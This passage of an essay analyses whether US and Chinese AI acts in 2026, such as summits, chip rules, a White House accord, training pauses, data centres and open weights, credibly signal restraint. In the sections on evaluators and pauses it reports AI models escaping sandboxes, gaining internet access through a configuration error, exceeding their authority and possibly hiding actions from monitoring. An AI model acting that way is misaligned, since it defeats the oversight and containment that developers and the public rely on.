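Resilience lowers a different term in the earlier calculation, the chance that a decisive advantage is possible. If a rival could protect itself well enough to halve that chance, from 30 to 15 per cent, the danger would again fall from 6 to 3 per cent, even if the rival's view of American intentions did not change. But American resilience mostly eases American fears. To ease Chinese fears, Washington would have to tolerate Chinese measures that make a disarming strike harder, such as better-hidden missiles, and limit its own efforts to defeat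 them.

Nuclear posture may be the most useful signal of intent from a state ahead in AI. The state could limit its missile defences and the forces that hunt missile submarines, which a rival can observe better than it can inspect an AI model. Patell and Guest note that the United States sometimes shaped its Cold War nuclear forces for stability, even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war. By contrast, according to Fearon, American missile defences and withdrawal from the treaty that limited them appear to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence can stop.

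## What AI programs have visibly done and what it cost them

In 2026 American and Chinese leaders, and the companies that build advanced AI, did many things that a rival could observe, though nobody has yet deposited chips with a neutral host or built the locked weapons that Patell and Guest discuss. The five tests for a change in posture apply to these acts as they do to tanks: differential cost, reversal time, visibility, who bears the cost, and whether an aggressor would do it anyway.

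Only a few of these acts were addressed to a foreign government. Companies mostly acted to make their systems safer, to satisfy the law or to sell more. A rival can still treat such an act as an index, though perhaps an index of the company's aims rather than the state's.

### What Trump and Xi told each other

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen on 19 November. After the first meeting, the White House announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also announced a direct channel for AI incidents but did not make clear which incidents would count. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion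 or a market crash would.

Accounts differ on how firm this agreement was. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit, the newspaper's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described only an agreement in principle to explore such a mechanism.

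A hotline requires little of either side, so agreeing to one reveals little about their aims. It might still prevent an accidental war. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wondered in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if one country's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got into the other's infrastructure. A government would call the intrusion an accident whether or not it had ordered it. The caller would need to offer evidence the other side could check against its own records, such as the times and addresses of the intrusion.

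On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry reported that Xi called for AI to stay under human control, but it described no specific mechanism.

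Bessent also gave two versions of the promise. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he speaks first of people taking part in "any military decisions" and then of no "major military operation" starting without a person involved. Under the second version, a drone could choose its own targets once a general had launched the operation.

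The armed forces of both countries have reasons to want fewer people in the loop. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (The Epoch Times) that on 30 September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. Neither plan breaks the promise, since a person could still approve each decision. But waiting for approval would sacrifice some of the speed that makes these systems attractive, and outsiders could hardly tell whether anyone was keeping the promise.

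On 16 November the Commerce Department also tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China, and the next day Beijing threatened countermeasures. Unlike a declaration, the rules cost American chip makers and foreign data centres some business, so Beijing has good reason to believe that Washington wants to keep its lead. Trump said as much after the summit, telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". The rules are much weaker evidence of what Washington would do with the lead, because a government seeking dominance would keep chips from its rival, but so would one that feared what the Chinese army might do with them.

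### Promises that companies made

On 29 September, between the two summits, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company is to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside evaluator and have a board committee oversee the arrangement.

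The accord fits on one page and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and, to some extent, its own tests. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes it as a light regulatory approach amid growing calls for rules. The accord was aimed at American voters and legislators more than Beijing, and it does not limit what the government may do with the companies' models.

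In July 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received anything near that share. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) cites the report as a case of a leading company falling short of a commitment to invest in safety.

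Outsiders could not have checked whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, because they would have needed its internal records of which jobs ran on which chips. The promise would also have mattered less over time, even if OpenAI had kept it. If a company's compute tripled every year, a fifth of its 2023 stock would be less than 1 per cent of its 2026 stock. A rival judging such a promise should check what total the share is measured against.

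Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, openly dropped a different promise, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under a new version of its policy that took effect in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor. The promise was a tied-hands commitment, and the company withdrew it by publishing a new document. The open change at least left readers correctly informed, whereas OpenAI's shortfall came to light through unnamed sources.

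Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a developer's statements of ethical commitment cannot by themselves signal ethical intent. She also sees a difficulty for companies similar to the one Montgomery describes for states. A company can send some signals without changing much, but signals that require large sacrifices may be incompatible with staying competitive. Anthropic's new condition about its lead is a response to the same problem.

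The offer of embedded evaluators goes further than the accord. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. A pilot gives some idea of what such evaluators can find. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a review of OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, which found several new weaknesses. One could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

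Findings that embarrass the company hosting the evaluators are more believable than praise, because the company would not have chosen those findings. But the evaluators ask whether a company can control its models, while a foreign government such as China's wants to know what the American armed forces would do with a model that the company controlled perfectly.

### Eleven days without training

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks for one kind of training. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models.

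The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and repaired the weaknesses they found. It resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

Chip rental prices give a rough upper limit on the cost. *SpaceX* (Heffernan, 2026), an article on an investment site, reports that Anthropic rents more than 220,000 chips in Memphis for 1.25 billion dollars a month. Leaving a cluster of that size idle for 11 days would waste about 460 million dollars, or 1 per cent of the lease's reported value up to 2029. OpenAI's cost could have been much smaller, since chips that are not training models can serve customers.

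An 11-day pause would matter little to a state that wanted dominance. If the state expected to gain a decisive lead in two years, the pause would lengthen the wait by about 1.5 per cent. It would also have its own reason to pause, because an aggressor doesn't want its AI systems to escape either.

OpenAI resumed its paused training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. A foreign analyst who relied on public statements might have thought for those three weeks that training was still on hold.

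In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority. The decision probably cost OpenAI sales, but the company still has the model. A state seeking a decisive lead would also want to keep its best systems off the market, where competitors could study them, so on the fifth test a shelved release is not evidence of restraint.

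### Buildings that a satellite can see

Data centres are AI's closest equivalent to armoured divisions in plain view. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, maintains a public database of the largest ones. Its *Methodology* describes how analysts find sites through news and satellite images, look up permits and company disclosures, and use models to estimate each site's power, compute and cost. The analysts need models because the images show roofs and cooling equipment, from which they have to infer how much power the chips can draw.

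In *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI estimates that this Nebraska site has 237 megawatts of power for computing equipment and cost 9.0 billion dollars. Its chips are equivalent to about 199,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that analysts use as a common unit. Epoch expects the site to reach 395 megawatts, a cost of 15.0 billion dollars and the equivalent of 904,000 H100s by the third quarter of 2028.

Power would grow by about two-thirds while compute grew more than fourfold, because newer chips do more work per megawatt. A rival that watched only the power supply would miss most of the growth in compute. Both cost figures work out to almost exactly $38 million per megawatt, which suggests that Epoch derives cost largely from power. If so, the cost estimate is not independent evidence.

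Building data centers on this scale is a large sunk cost, but it cannot show restraint, since a state seeking dominance would build at least as much. According to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, which uses Epoch's estimates, the largest site today is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. Two sites planned for OpenAI, at about $60 billion each, would have more than four times as much by 2030. Companies are building these sites to sell AI services, but a foreign general staff has to plan for their other possible uses.

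Not building would show restraint, and some American projects have stalled. Local opposition and lawsuits have delayed the Stratos site in Utah, which would start at 1.5 gigawatts, or about 57 billion dollars of construction at Omaha's price per megawatt. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, updated on 18 November 2026, lists eight projects that local people or courts have contested, blocked or cancelled, and 96 sites from Epoch's data that are running or under construction. Beijing would be wrong to read these delays as a signal from Washington, which supports the building.

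A state that expected an attack would have reason to put its chips underground or spread them among small sites. Colossus 2 stands in the open, with 89 gas turbines on its campus, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. Leaving such a site exposed resembles leaving a Pacific base unfortified. Moving it underground would take years, and any rival can see that nobody has begun. But the companies chose their sites for cheap land, power and speed, so a rival can infer from the exposure that they don't expect an attack soon, but very little about what the government would do with a lead.

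Not all the large sites are in the United States. DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, Malaysia, fifth on Kiplinger's list, has the equivalent of 584,000 H100s. Chips abroad could serve as Patell and Guest's deposit if a host agreed to seize them when Washington broke a promise, but none has. At present Washington has most of the leverage, because Chinese companies rent American chips in foreign data centres and it can cut them off, as it began to do on 16 November.

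### China on the same terms

A rival can also look for intent in China's chip purchases. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced American chip that China may buy under licence, but Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of them while they develop their own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind. If he is right, China is accepting weaker compute now to be free of American pressure later.

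That is a real sacrifice, but it resembles the chip restrictions on the five tests. China would make it to escape a supplier that keeps tightening the rules if it wanted only security, or to be ready for sanctions if it planned to attack Taiwan. The orders are also visible mainly to the sellers and Washington, and Beijing could reverse course in months by placing larger ones.

Outsiders know less about the location and amount of Chinese compute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes Epoch's database as tracking US construction. The database now also covers Malaysia, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger data centre and its implications for China's compute gap. Kiplinger lists no Chinese site among the five largest data centres today or in 2030. China may have none that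 large, or analysts may be less able to estimate their size without American-style permits and company filings.

Chinese declarations reveal no more about intent than American ones. Xi's call in July 2026 for shared rules and technical standards, which EconoTimes also mentions, could come from a government that fears the technology or from one that is behind and wants to slow its rival. There is little public information about pauses, outside reviews or escaped agents at Chinese companies. A lack of reported incidents could mean that a programme has had none or that it hides them, so Washington is in much the same position as the analysts who could not see into China's warhead depots.

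### What a company cannot take back

Some developers, including DeepSeek and Xiaomi in China and Meta in the United States, have published model weights so that anyone can run the models. Open release does very well on two of the tests because rivals can download and examine the model, and the developer can never recall it.

Whether publishing a model's weights shows restraint depends on who publishes them and how strong the model is. A country that published its strongest model would give up much of its lead, which a state seeking dominance would be very reluctant to do. But the strongest models stay private. Companies that publish weights have mostly been behind the leaders, so they give up little and may win customers. Publishing also makes the model available to criminals, so a rival may see the release as a danger.

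Bessent's comments show one way a rival can interpret foreign models. He warned that they are increasing rapidly, called them "predominantly Chinese" and dangerous, and said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. The last claim is wrong, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its own agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Still, the claim suggests that Chinese companies should not expect their releases to reassure the US Treasury.

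Better protection of private model weights is an ambiguous signal of intent. OpenAI's new barriers against escaping agents make accidental intrusion into foreign networks less likely, which benefits everyone. Barriers against theft preserve a lead over rivals, so an aggressor would want them more than anyone.

When a state spends on defending its own networks, it raises the same problem that Jervis found with city defences. Bessent added to the problem by saying that the best defence was for American laboratories to continue at the frontier, which looks to Beijing the same as a bid for dominance.

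Defensive work that also protects a rival is different, and the September pause produced one small example. While testing its barriers, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. An attacker could have used it to run code on other people's machines. OpenAI told the maintainers, who released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw.

A government planning cyberattacks would have preferred to keep such a flaw secret and use it. Once the flaw is public, it loses most of its value as a weapon, and nobody can make it secret again. But the maintainers had already fixed the root cause in the source code in February, without knowing it was a security problem or releasing a new version, so the flaw would have disappeared eventually anyway. One disclosure also doesn't show how many other flaws OpenAI or the government may be holding.

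### How the acts compare

The table applies the five tests to the main acts. The first three rows cover dealings between the two governments, and the fourth covers China's purchases. The remaining rows cover what companies did for safety, reputation or sales.

| Act | Price, and who pays | Differential cost | Time to undo | What outsiders can confirm | Would an aggressor do it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
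| Incident channel and talks, September 2026 | Officials' time | Almost none | At once | That the talks take place | Yes |
| Promise of human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Slower weapons, if the armed forces keep it | High if kept, none if broken | At once | Almost nothing | It would make the promise |
| Limits on Chinese use of American chips abroad, November 2026 | Lost business for chip makers and data centres | None, since it helps an aggressor | Days or weeks | The rules, and some of the enforcement | Yes |
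| China's small orders of H200 chips | Weaker compute for Chinese developers | Little | Months | Little, except to sellers and Washington | Yes |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Staff and audits, paid for by companies | Little | At once, without penalty | Signatures, and any audits that companies publish | Yes |
| OpenAI's 11-day pause, September 2026 | At most some hundreds of millions of dollars, paid by OpenAI | Little | Days | Only what OpenAI announces | Yes, to control its own systems |
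| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Lost sales for OpenAI | None if the state can still use the model | Days | That it is not on sale | Yes |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Some risk to trade secrets | Moderate if they could see military work | Days | The findings they publish | Yes, if they look only at safety |
| Exposed data centres | Risk of losing billions of dollars of equipment in an attack | Moderate | Years | Location and approximate size | Perhaps, to build faster |
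| Publishing a model's weights | The developer's exclusive use | High for the leader's best model, low for others | Never | The model itself | Only with a model that it can spare |
| Disclosing the Brotli flaw, 2026 | A possible means of attack | High for that flaw, small overall | Never | The flaw and its repair | Perhaps, if it has others |

Publishing the weights of a leading model would be the closest equivalent to scrapping a modern weapon under inspection, and no leading AI program has done this with its best system. The Brotli disclosure takes the form of a credible signal, but on a very small scale. The summit statements and the accord are declarations, and so are the companies' safety promises until outsiders can check whether they are kept. The pauses cost money, but rivals learned about them through announcements, and a company can end a pause without telling anybody.

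The nearest equivalent to scrapping tanks would be for a government to dismantle a large data centre. With one like Omaha, it would lose 9 billion dollars of equipment. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives construction times from just over a year to about 3.6 years, long enough for a rival to notice a replacement. Faster options weaken the comparison. SpaceX put its first Memphis cluster into an old factory in 122 days, according to Heffernan, and a government in a hurry could rent or requisition private chips instead of building.

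A rival should also avoid treating small pieces of evidence with a common source as independent. Suppose a Chinese analyst is 40 per cent confident that Washington would not abuse a lead, and thinks each of three company acts is one and a half times as likely if the country is restrained as if it is not. If the acts were independent, the three together would raise her confidence to about 69 per cent. If they all came from one motive, such as customers' fear of AI systems that escape control, they would count as a single act and raise it only to 50 per cent.

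### What a rival can check now

The scale of the largest programmes is the easiest thing to check. Foreign governments can buy the satellite images that Epoch uses, and American permits and company filings are often public. SpaceX, for example, reported in a quarterly filing that its AI chips could draw 1.4 gigawatts in June 2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier.

Even for data centers, estimates differ. According to datacenterrichness's *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch ranked Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells similar research, ranked it fourth. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one site, whether or not a network connects them, so a rival cannot assume that they can all work on one model. Aerial photographs of Memphis show buildings where there was bare earth a few months earlier, but Tom's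 Hardware notes that they don't show whether the chips are inside yet.

Outsiders mostly cannot see what happens inside a data center. Epoch labels Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as speculative, although Google owns both the chips and the laboratory. In Memphis, the company using the chips competes with their owner. If outsiders cannot tell who is using a cluster, they cannot tell whether it is training a model for the army.

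*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assesses which kinds of agreement governments could verify. It deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres. The table matches four of the paper's categories with the acts of 2026, but only approximately, since none of these acts is a treaty.

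| Act or promise | Nearest kind of agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China exchange on testing models | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Incident channel | Detecting and responding to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Pauses and other limits on training | Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
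| Human involvement in military decisions | Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The promise about military decisions matters most to a rival's safety, but it is also the hardest to verify. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and an inspector who examined its software would learn military secrets.

Limits on training are more promising. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which devices on a data centre's network would record a short code for each piece of data that passes. The code would reveal nothing about the data but would not match if anyone altered the data later. The operator would then supply the data to a neutral data centre that both governments had built and inspected. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the codes, test whether the work had followed the rules, and release only the result.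 *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) presents this kind of tool as the way to make AI governance credible without states or firms exposing their secrets.

Baker and colleagues consider six separate ways to check compliance. Three rely on hardware: features built into the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a state could put a data centre underground or underwater.

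Power readings could help somewhat in detecting a false pause, because training and serving customers draw power in different patterns. The readings are too coarse to show which model is being trained or for what purpose. Precise checks might need one device per AI chip, or millions of devices that nobody has made yet, though one per server rack would be enough if governments accepted larger errors. Harack and colleagues think hardware outside the chips could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take years.

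Methods that rely on people could start soonest, because secret projects need staff, who can talk. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many who built or maintained the data centres. They warn that these numbers may fall as AI takes over more of the engineering, and a government that trained a forbidden model with a few dozen trusted people would have far fewer potential whistleblowers.
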